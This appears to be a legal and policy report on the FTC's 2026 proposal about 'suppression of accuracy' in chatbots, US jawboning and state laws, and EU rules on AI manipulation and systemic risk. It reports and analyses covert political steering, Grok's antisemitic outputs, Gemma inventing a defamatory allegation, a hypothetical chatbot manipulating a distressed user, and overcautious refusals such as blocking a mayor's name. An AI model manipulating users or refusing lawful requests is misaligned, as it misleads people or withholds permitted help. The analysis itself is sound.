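Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, targeted state AI laws. It gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC released its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 1 July 2026, more than six months after the order.

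The FTC's commissioners voted 2-0 to release the policy statement for public comment (FTC, 2026). Trump had dismissed the Commission's two Democratic members in March 2025. A policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can issue, and the law firm BCLP calls it "curious" that the FTC asked for comments on one (*Ctrl Alt Deceive*, 2026).

The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the Commission's own 1983 guidance, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choices. Earlier AI cases concerned advertising, such as a company's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. The new proposal extends the idea to how a company shapes a chatbot's answers:

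1. AI companies market their systems as drawing on human knowledge to do what users ask, so users reasonably expect accurate answers.
2. A company that steers its system towards another objective without saying so defeats that expectation.
3. The omission is material, because users might behave differently if they knew.
4. The steering is therefore likely to be deceptive, even if the company did it to obey a state law.
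5. The company can avoid deceiving anyone by clearly disclosing its other objective.
6. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with the FTC Act and must give way.

*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, concedes that this has "intuitive appeal". The secret changes to Grok show that this also addresses a real problem.

### What users expect

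The FTC offers little evidence that users expect what it says they expect. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, points out that the proposal doesn't identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer. According to the joint comment by Public Knowledge and its partners, the proposal also cites no survey, although the FTC requires companies to have evidence for their claims.

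The Commission does cite marketing, quoting xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The three groups reply that these promises differ, which suggests users can already choose among chatbots with different aims. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank generally sceptical of heavy regulation, says a slogan like Grok's is probably puffery, a boast too vague for anyone to rely on. It also found warnings about errors in the terms or help pages of six providers. OpenAI, for example, says accuracy "will never reach 100%".

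Those warnings address only part of the FTC's argument, because someone who reads that a chatbot makes mistakes will expect accidental errors rather than a secret instruction to favour one side.

A bigger problem is that the proposal never settles what accuracy means. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) predicts that companies will object to undefined terms such as "objectivity" and "best output". A chatbot can't be accurate about whether the United States should copy Germany's hate speech law in the same way that it can be accurate about the law's contents. The Commission admits that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

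A narrower version of the first premise would survive these objections. Users who ask an open political question probably expect that nobody has secretly told the chatbot which side to favour. The FTC could survey users to test this without having to decide what an accurate answer to the question was.

### Steering away from what?

No chatbot has an unsteered baseline, though the premise about steering seems to assume one. If "steering" means any deliberate shaping, every developer with a chatbot on the market steers it and has something to disclose.

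But the lack of a neutral baseline doesn't completely defeat the theory. No financial adviser gives neutral advice either, yet one who secretly takes commission for recommending a fund still deceives clients, because the interest behind the advice is hidden. A regulator could look for something similarly hidden in a chatbot, such as an instruction that contradicts what the company has told users. That would catch far less than the FTC's test of whether an objective is "unexpected".

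The FTC's claim that steering is material has better support than its critics suggest. Users were less willing to keep the secretly instructed chatbot that Velez and colleagues built, and Republicans in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall were more interested in models told to be neutral. Political slant evidently affects some people's choice of chatbot, but the FTC would still have to show this for a particular product and claim or omission.

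### Who decides what is ideological

The constitutional objection is strongest where the FTC infers deception from steering. Officials have to judge what a chatbot said to decide that the company suppressed accuracy for ideological reasons. The three groups compare this to an agency announcing that newspapers have promised readers the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a warning. The comparison isn't exact, because readers usually know a newspaper's politics and critics can all read the same edition. But it shows how much power the theory would give to whoever runs the FTC.

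The groups say that even a standard applied without political bias would be viewpoint discrimination, meaning that the government treats speech differently depending on the opinion expressed. That claim is too strong if the rule only stops companies from lying about their products. Their better evidence is the FTC's choice of examples, both of which describe aims associated with the left. In its proposal, the FTC warns about developers who train a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts, and about companies that put "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy.

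The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, where the Supreme Court said the government may not regulate private speech to balance the marketplace of ideas. ICLE reaches a similar conclusion from *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), in which a New York federal court protected a Chinese search engine accused of hiding pro-democracy material. The FTC could respond that those cases concerned editorial choices, not false statements to customers, but that argument works only if the FTC can identify such a statement. ICLE accepts that the FTC may act against specific, material falsehoods in advertising, but not merely because it disagrees with a chatbot's answer.

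A later administration could also use the theory against answers with the opposite slant. In *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the law firm Spencer Fane warns that the theory could serve "similar – or opposite" philosophies. For example, a future Commission might accuse a company of suppressing accurate chatbot answers about climate science. The proposal's Republican supporters would then probably want to abolish the power they had helped create.

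### Disclosure as a cure

The FTC presents disclosure as a way to avoid a violation but says little about what a company would have to write. The notice must be prominent, can't be hidden in small print, and must become more "persistent and prominent" the further the chatbot departs from what users expect. A company wouldn't know whether its notice was good enough until the Commission told it.

The Supreme Court sometimes allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech. The joint comment argues that the FTC instead wants a company to confess that it has put ideology above accuracy. The ACLU adds that courts have repeatedly rejected laws that make platforms state their policy views on politically charged topics.

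No company can stop shaping its model's answers, so each must choose between giving a notice and risking an investigation. This weakens the reply the FTC could make, that it isn't forcing anyone to speak because a company can stop steering. The compelled-speech objection also depends on the notice's wording. It is stronger against "This assistant ranks equity above truth," an accusation the developer would dispute, than against "Our system prompt tells the assistant to argue against hate speech bans," a fact that anyone with access to the prompt can check.

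For that reason, the three groups think a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might survive in court. The text already exists, and publishing it doesn't oblige a company to accept the government's description of the company's values. The purchasing order already lets vendors comply in roughly this way. Oddly, the FTC's proposal for the public is less precise than that rule for government suppliers. Users might not notice or understand such disclosures.

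### Colorado and the limits of federal power

The FTC's main example of a state law that causes deception is Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions. According to Executive Order 14365, this requirement could force models to produce false results. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had already repealed the law by the time the FTC published its proposal.

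The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits, and excludes those not intended for such uses. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses using their systems must notify the people affected. As described here, it does not set rules for how a general chatbot answers questions about hate speech.

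According to the ACLU, the FTC has also confused speech with conduct. Rejecting a tenant because of race is illegal whether a landlord or a computer does it, so a law against it doesn't suppress a truthful statement. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) uses the FTC's premise about consumer expectations to argue the opposite. A reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including state civil rights law, so obeying it can hardly be deceptive. This reply is persuasive for decisions about housing or jobs, but it would be weaker if a state ordered chatbots to slant their political answers, because few users would know about the order.

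Another problem with the proposal's claim about federal power is that a policy statement doesn't have the force of law. The three groups recall that the Federal Communications Commission adopted an internet policy statement in 2005 and tried to enforce its principles in a 2008 order against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010, noting that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority".

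The two sets of rules also don't obviously conflict. Federal law overrides a state law when a company can't obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5. The FTC argues that disclosure cures the deception, which makes such a conflict even less likely. A company could satisfy both governments by following Colorado's rules and telling its users that it does so.

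Trying to comply with a state law is no defence for a company that lies about its product. Both ICLE and the three groups accept this more modest claim, and the FTC didn't need a new theory of accuracy to make it.

### Who supports the proposal

Hardly anyone outside the administration seems to have backed the proposal in full. Among the published comments, Sayyed (2026), posted on the website of the think tank TechFreedom, comes closest to supporting it. Sayyed says that the proposal addresses a "genuine consumer protection concern", that several parts rest on established law, and that people who use AI for important decisions should know if its designers had very different aims from the ones they would expect. But Sayyed objects that the FTC infers an industry-wide promise from marketing language, much of which the agency's own guidance would treat as puffery.

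Free-market groups support the FTC's attack on state AI regulation more than its theory of deception. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills, mostly in the states, and fears that large states such as California will set rules for the whole country. It wants Congress to write a national framework and opposes what it calls "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC. EPIC answers that most state AI bills fail and that the ones being considered usually cover narrow uses. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

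The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even as a proposal, the document may influence companies that would rather adjust their chatbots than face the expense of an investigation.

### Two chatbots with secret instructions

Two hypothetical companies sell general-purpose chatbots. One has secretly told its chatbot to favour free speech whenever someone asks about hate speech laws, and the other has secretly told its chatbot to favour restrictions. Both chatbots use accurate facts and sound arguments, and both companies advertise "a helpful assistant for any question".

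On a neutral reading of the FTC's theory, the two cases are the same. Each company has an undisclosed objective that a user asking an open question wouldn't expect. Users of either chatbot might have chosen a different one if they had known. Each company could solve the problem with a clear notice, such as "This assistant argues for free speech".

Each company could also argue that its instruction makes the chatbot more accurate, the first because free speech is the best answer and the second because restrictions are. To accept one defence and reject the other, the Commission would have to decide whether hate speech laws are a good idea. It could avoid this only by ignoring the merits of both answers and comparing each company's instructions with what the company had told users.

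The proposal gives little reason to expect that restraint. An instruction to favour restrictions to protect minorities looks a lot like the "equity" objective in the FTC's examples. An instruction to favour free speech matches the administration's stated policy that AI shouldn't silence lawful expression. Officials could easily see ideology in a chatbot told to favour restrictions and accuracy in one told to favour free speech.

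Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also expect selective enforcement. They note that the FTC took no action against xAI over Grok's remarks about "white genocide" or its praise of Hitler, and that the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million shortly afterwards. The contract is weak evidence of favouritism, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI won similar ones that summer. The lack of any FTC inquiry is stronger evidence, because those incidents fit the Commission's theory better than anything in Colorado.

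The case would be much easier if either company had advertised its chatbot as politically balanced. That claim would be specific and false, so ordinary deception law would cover it. The theory also works well when a chatbot redirects a user's request. If someone asks for a post supporting a ban and receives one opposing it, the request already states what the user wanted, and nobody has to define an accurate view of hate speech law.

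A business that writes the secret instruction for another company's model could also be responsible. Spencer Fane, a law firm, thinks the FTC's reasoning could reach any company that uses AI significantly in dealing with consumers. A civil liberties group that openly runs a chatbot with a point of view would face little risk. The risk would be greater for a shop that gives its assistant chatbot a hidden political instruction, even if the developer let the shop mark that instruction confidential.

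### Pressure without a rule

Officials can also influence chatbots by jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a private company to change what it publishes or permits. Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it into suppressing speech. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York regulator who allegedly pressed insurers to cut ties with the gun rights group. Persuasion can be hard to tell from a threat when even a polite letter comes from someone with the power to investigate the company.

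Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote to Google in October 2025 about Gemma, an AI model for developers. When asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, Gemma had invented an allegation involving a state trooper and supplied links that didn't support it. Blackburn called the answer defamation, accused Google of a pattern of bias against conservatives, and told the company to shut Gemma down until it could control the model. Google soon removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, but kept it available to developers elsewhere. The company said it had never meant the model for factual questions from consumers.

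The senator's complaint about the false allegation was reasonable, since a made-up accusation of a serious crime can destroy a reputation and free speech law gives defamation limited protection. The evidence of political bias was much weaker, because models invent facts about people of all parties. Her demand was also far broader than the harm, since Google could have corrected or blocked false claims about her without changing Gemma's other answers. She couldn't fine Google on her own, but she sat on the committee that oversees the industry. Google also had its own reasons to act, so the episode doesn't prove that she coerced it.

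In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general at the time, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after several chatbots put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey demanded internal records and suggested that the companies might have broken the state's consumer protection law by advertising their chatbots as neutral. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

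The FTC proposed much the same theory a year later. A ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion, and Bailey was treating an unwelcome opinion as possible fraud. Unlike Blackburn, he could investigate and sue. A company that wanted to avoid the expense could stop its chatbot from ranking presidents without users ever learning why.

The government can also put pressure on developers because it is a large customer. In February 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about military uses of Claude, not its political answers. A federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but an appeals court upheld a parallel one in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply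 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Other developers may conclude that publicly disagreeing with the government could hurt their business.

In June 2026, the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act, which would let people sue federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, altering or removing speech. The bill would not cover state officials, so it wouldn't have helped the companies that received Bailey's letters.

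### State laws on what chatbots may tell adults

Most state chatbot laws concern children or require a notice that the user is talking to a machine, but a few limit what adults may hear. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Adults there can't choose a chatbot offered as therapy in place of a therapist, even if they would prefer one or can't afford a therapist.

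California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide or self-harm from reaching users of any age. The purpose is easy to defend after the death of Sewell Setzer, but the law could restrict expression if companies apply it too cautiously. A chatbot that avoids every mention of suicide can't properly answer a question about whether assisted dying should be legal.

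A Texas law aimed directly at manipulation took effect in January 2026. It bans developing or deploying an AI system that intentionally aims to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit a crime. Because the law requires intent, it protects a company whose chatbot merely gives a bad answer. But the ban on encouraging crime covers more than incitement to imminent lawless action, which the First Amendment allows states to punish. A campaign group's chatbot that urged supporters to join an illegal but peaceful sit-in might break the Texas law, although a leaflet with the same words would normally be lawful.

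The laws that come closest to ordinary political debate restrict deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings, in elections. Thirty states have passed such a law, according to the joint comment. These laws can stop an adult from using AI to make a satirical video of a candidate, and the ACLU cites federal rulings in California and Hawaii that protect political speech made with AI. A company that blocks requests for such videos is steering its system away from what users asked for, as the FTC describes. The three groups doubt that the FTC will pursue the deepfake laws of Texas or Florida as it has pursued Colorado's.

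## How the European Union regulates manipulation by chatbots

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans AI from using manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It also requires developers of the most capable models to look for wider dangers to society. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, puts similar duties on the largest platforms and search engines, a group that has included ChatGPT since August 2026. The ban is so narrow that an ordinary political answer will hardly ever break it. The duties to look for wider dangers are much vaguer and cause most of the concern about free expression.

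### The four elements of the ban

The ban, in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, took effect on 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers companies that put an AI system on the market and businesses that use one. People who use a chatbot for personal purposes have no duties under it.

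The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the article. The guidelines were published two days after the ban took effect. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

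A breach of the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires four elements: a forbidden technique, a material distortion of someone's behaviour, an impaired decision, and significant harm. Each must plausibly lead to the next. The European Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines under the Act.

The article covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" and deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques work without a person's awareness, such as by flashing an image too quickly to notice. The Commission also counts misdirection as subliminal, where a system draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. Manipulative techniques undermine people's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. The ban covers them even when people notice the influence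 but can't resist it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people.

The Commission reads the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques as one that can apply even when nobody intended the manipulation. A system might pick up such techniques from its training text, or learn them because they win approval from human raters. Incidental manipulation doesn't count if the provider took suitable precautions. Invented facts may not count as deception if the provider warned users about them and built in safeguards. That exception is weaker for systems intended for or used in sensitive areas, which the Commission says include elections.

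The distortion of behaviour must be substantial. The Commission borrows its approach from consumer law, under which an authority considers how an average person would probably react and doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. If a system tailors its manipulation to one person, the authority can consider that person instead. The Court of Justice has also held, in a consumer case, that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's choices. A company therefore can't defend its chatbot just by showing that every sentence was true.

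The EU AI Act bans a manipulative technique only if it appreciably reduces people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. The European Commission's interpretation of this test includes damage to the way people form opinions and beliefs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls a similar reference to opinions, in the passage on subliminal techniques, highly subjective and possibly difficult to apply. The Act itself requires a decision, so a changed opinion is probably not enough.

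The main types of harm are physical, psychological, and financial or economic. Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, its scale, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the affected people are. The European Commission also mentions broader harm to society, but mostly as something that may accompany harm to individuals.

### What the Commission treats as lawful persuasion

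In persuasion, as the Commission describes it, people are told openly what the system is trying to do and given relevant, accurate information that they are able to judge. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Neither advertising nor personalisation is manipulative in itself. Even subliminal techniques can be acceptable if users consent, as in the Commission's example of a language-learning system whose users know about the technique and agree to it.

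The Commission also writes that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties. That description fits a shop assistant better than a political campaigner, who may only want to win. If alignment were a strict requirement, much honest advocacy would no longer count as lawful persuasion, but it would still not be illegal, because an authority would have to prove all four elements of the ban.

### Three cases

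Suppose a chatbot answers "Should the law ban hate speech?" with three accurate arguments against a ban and none for one. The closest manipulative technique is misdirection, since the answer draws attention away from the case for a ban. But the user can easily ask for that case, so it would be hard to show that the answer seriously impaired their judgment. The user may not make any decision either, and even signing a petition would do them no physical, psychological or financial harm. If the chatbot also invented a prosecution, the answer would be deceptive but still wouldn't cause such harm, so the EU's ban on manipulation almost certainly doesn't apply in either case.

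A business that secretly instructs its chatbot to favour one party in the month before an election comes closer to prohibited manipulation, because it hides an objective that the Commission expects a lawful persuader to explain. A vote is clearly a decision, but whether the instruction distorts voters' behaviour depends on how they use the chatbot. In the experiment with eight weeks of hidden hints, opinions barely moved, which seems to be the kind of minor influence that the Commission excludes. A full conversation about the election can have a much larger effect.

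Harm is again difficult to show. Voters who switch parties haven't suffered an injury or lost money, and an authority that called their new choice harmful would be taking sides in the election. The Future of Privacy Forum gives a similar example, in which automated profiling for political targeting significantly affects citizens without causing them significant harm. An authority could argue that the business has wronged thousands of voters, who can't take their votes back. But the Commission lists scale and reversibility only as ways to judge how serious a harm is, so the authority would first have to show that a misinformed vote is a kind of harm the rule covers.

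Other EU rules fit this case better. The AI Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so their providers must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. A separate regulation on political advertising requires labels on paid political messages and allows them to be targeted only with personal data that people have supplied themselves and explicitly agreed to share for that purpose. This regulation could apply if a party paid for the chatbot's slant.

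In the third case, a man tells a chatbot that he has lost his job, that his partner has left him and that he can't sleep. The chatbot tells him that immigrants are to blame, that his friends don't care and that only it understands him. After several weeks he agrees with it about immigration. The chatbot has exploited his distress, which is plainly manipulative and may well have impaired his judgment. If only his opinion changes, the ban probably still doesn't apply. It could apply if he cuts himself off from his friends and becomes seriously depressed, or if he attacks someone. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour.

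Another ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the person was less able to make an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that uses migrants' discontent to push them towards extremist views, including violence. The man's unemployment might bring him under this ban, but his loneliness wouldn't. The Commission regards loneliness and grievances as things anyone may experience, though it accepts that Article 5(1)(a) may cover their exploitation. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a study with Sciences Po for the European consumer organisation BEUC, found that uncertain definitions limit the use of Article 5 against companion chatbots.

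The harm requirement lets a business covertly influence voters without breaking the ban. But it also stops officials from using the ban against a chatbot merely because it persuaded people of something the government dislikes.

### Duties for the most capable models

The AI Act also regulates models with "systemic risk", broadly those at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Experts who led work on the rules for these models assumed that the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Those companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

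The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out how AI companies can comply with EU rules. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply, and Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed. Every signatory must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with three other risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; and cyberattacks.

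The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables someone to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition particularly emphasises long exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

This is much broader than Article 5(1)(a). It covers beliefs as well as behaviour, and it doesn't require anyone to make an impaired decision or suffer a specific harm. It also groups persuasion with deception. The word "distort" should exclude honest argument, but that distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot that changes people's minds with twenty claims, most of them true.

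According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must identify the risks, estimate how likely and severe each one is, decide whether it is acceptable, and reduce it if it isn't. They repeat this until every risk is acceptable. They also write scenarios of how each risk could arise, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A developer might imagine a campaign that uses its model to talk to a million voters, then measure how much the model changes opinions and how often it uses manipulative tactics. Google DeepMind already tests for both under its own framework.

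Companies still have considerable freedom to decide which scenarios of harmful manipulation matter. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has discussed how to identify such scenarios.

The focus on the largest models also leaves a gap. The British persuasion experiments showed that a campaign could make a model far below the threshold about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

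These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began only in August 2026.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services, whatever model they run on. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules. A service qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT had 159 million in the six months to March 2026, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI had reported 41.3 million.

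OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). It must then assess and reduce the systemic risks that ChatGPT creates, which under the DSA include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public debate. A hidden political slant could therefore matter under the DSA even if it didn't cause the harm that Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act requires.

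*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) predicts that many questions about the designation will be answered only as the Commission supervises OpenAI. One is how rules for search engines will apply to answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. Another concerns the DSA's ban on designs that deceive or manipulate users. The ban applies to online platforms, so it seems not to cover ChatGPT, which the Commission classed as a search engine.

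A chatbot can also come under the DSA as part of a larger service. Google has submitted a risk assessment for the AI summaries in its search results. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, the Commission called in X to discuss the chatbot, and Poland's government asked for an investigation. The Commission opened a formal investigation in January 2026, prompted by sexualised images that Grok had made of real people.

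### The Dutch test of voting advice

A Dutch experiment suggests what a risk assessment for elections might find. In October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers. Particle News' *Dutch regulator warns voters off AI chatbots after tests show skew* identifies them as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot. The authority gave the chatbots simulated voters whose views matched the positions of Dutch parties. It then compared their advice with that of Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match people with parties based on their answers to policy questions.

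The chatbots kept recommending the same two parties, Geert Wilders's far-right PVV and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. One of the two came first in more than 56% of cases, and for one chatbot in more than 80%, according to *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The PVV's share was 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA's was 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The chatbots almost never suggested the centre-right CDA, even to voters who agreed with it. The CDA won 18 of the 150 seats in parliament eight days after the authority's warning.

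A chatbot that sends the CDA's natural supporters elsewhere is giving poor advice by any standard, though the voting websites aren't perfectly neutral either, since somebody chooses their questions and decides how much each answer counts. The authority attributed the poor advice to how the systems work and did not accuse anyone of partisan manipulation. The results support that view, because a company secretly backing one side would be unlikely to send voters to both the far right and the left. The chatbots may have reduced each side to its best-known party.

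Bad advice could still affect many people. In a survey reported in the University of Amsterdam's *Don’t ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17.2% of Dutch respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI how to vote, and another 18.6% said they might. Among respondents aged 55 and older, 5.9% said they were likely to.

Article 5(1)(a) is poorly suited to this problem. Wrong recommendations might count as misleading information, particularly as the Commission is less forgiving of errors related to elections, but the chatbots used no obvious manipulative technique, and the harm would be as hard to establish as with the partisan chatbot. The high-risk rules don't fit well either, because nobody built these general-purpose chatbots to influence votes. The DSA is more suitable because it requires providers to consider risks to elections whether or not they intended them.

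The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, asked companies to prevent their chatbots "from being used as voting guides", according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). How much this would restrict expression depends on how companies did it. A chatbot could decline to pick a party, link to StemWijzer and still explain where each party stands on hate speech laws. But a company worried about its regulator might find it easier to block every question that mentions a party.

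### Article 10 of the European Convention

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information without interference by public authorities. A state may restrict expression only if it meets what is essentially the three-part test. The European Court of Human Rights applies these rules to states. The EU hasn't joined the Convention, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights gives corresponding rights the same meaning. The European Commission accepts that authorities must interpret the AI Act in light of both.

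The Strasbourg court has long held that Article 10 protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". It also protects some false statements. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), Ukraine had prosecuted a man who spread a false report during an election, claiming that President Kuchma had died. The court found a violation and held that people may pass on information even if they strongly suspect it is untrue. But in *Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021), it accepted a ruling against a journalist who had accused a mayor of choosing the site of a harvest festival to win votes. The journalist had been given a fair chance to support the claim, and the court said he should have tried in good faith to check it.

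The court tends to distinguish deliberate lies from honest mistakes. A chatbot's false statements are usually neither, because the chatbot doesn't lie knowingly and nobody at the company has checked them in good faith. It would make more sense to ask whether the company took reasonable care, much as the Commission does with invented facts.

Article 10 gives weaker protection to hate speech itself. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues criticise the court for sometimes allowing states to punish speech that is merely insulting, and they expect it to treat AI-generated text the same way. The court's approach matters little for a post arguing for or against a hate speech ban, because such a post is political debate. It matters more when a user asks a chatbot to write a joke that such a ban might cover.

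Article 5(1)(a) would probably survive a challenge under these rules, because it requires serious harm and doesn't cover ordinary persuasion. The duties on systemic risk are harder to judge and to challenge, because they don't forbid any particular answer. If a company blocks posts about hate speech laws to reduce its risks, the user has no official order to challenge in court.

### Do vague duties make companies too cautious?

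Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues rank the EU second of the six jurisdictions they compare for protecting expression in AI, behind the United States. Their main concern is the duty to reduce systemic risk under both the AI Act and the DSA. Their argument has two parts:

1. The duties are too vague for a company to know what they require. The AI Act refers to negative effects on "society as a whole", and the code of practice mentions "false", "hateful" and "radicalizing" content without limiting these to illegal speech.
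2. A company that risks a large fine for allowing too much, and little or nothing for refusing too much, will refuse lawful requests.

Vagueness also makes it easier for officials to apply pressure. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner. Before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump in 2024, Breton reminded X of its duties under the DSA and warned Musk about "harmful content". This was jawboning much like that of American officials, but the Commission, unlike them, has standing powers over X's systemic risks.

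They also cite three legal scholars who argue that the DSA leaves companies to decide whether a restriction is proportionate. A court would weigh the restriction against the aim that justifies it, while a company weighs it against a risk that the company itself has described.

The best evidence that legal risk makes developers overcautious comes from defamation. ChatGPT used to cut off conversations that included the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements ChatGPT had made about him. Blocking his name prevented true statements about him as well as false ones. The Digital Services Act (DSA) shields a platform from liability for its users' posts until it learns that the posts are illegal, but a developer probably can't use that shield for text its own model wrote. European defamation law therefore gives developers a similar incentive to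 be overcautious.

Defenders of the rules can reply that the thresholds are high and that rights safeguards already exist. The argument about thresholds is persuasive for Article 5(1)(a), which applies only when four elements are present and must be read narrowly, but it is much weaker for systemic risk. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties may cover only 5 to 15 companies, but those companies make the models behind most of the best-known chatbots, so a cautious rule at one of them could affect millions of people.

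The Digital Services Act (DSA) treats harm to freedom of expression as a systemic risk in its own right, and it requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they choose how to reduce other risks. On paper, a chatbot that refuses too much is therefore a problem under the DSA, just like one that misleads voters. These safeguards will work only if the Commission is as willing to question companies about needless refusals as about harmful answers.

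The refusal tests so far offer little support for either side. Mistral, a French company, supplied 95% of the controversial text requested in the 2025 test, well ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, so being based in the EU doesn't make a developer restrictive. But the researchers ran that test in August and September, just as the AI Act's duties for new models began and a year before the Commission could impose fines. A better test would send ChatGPT the same requests from inside and outside the EU, before and after OpenAI's obligations under the DSA begin in January 2027.

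## How China, India, South Korea, Brazil and Turkey control chatbot answers

European law mostly requires companies to reduce certain risks and lets them decide how to word answers. Other governments act on the answers more directly: China prescribes what answers may contain, India and South Korea rely largely on the threat of liability, Brazil restricts what chatbots may say about candidates, and Turkey has blocked answers after they appeared. The strictness of a law's text is a poor guide to how much the law changes what users read.

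### China: what a model must refuse and what it must answer

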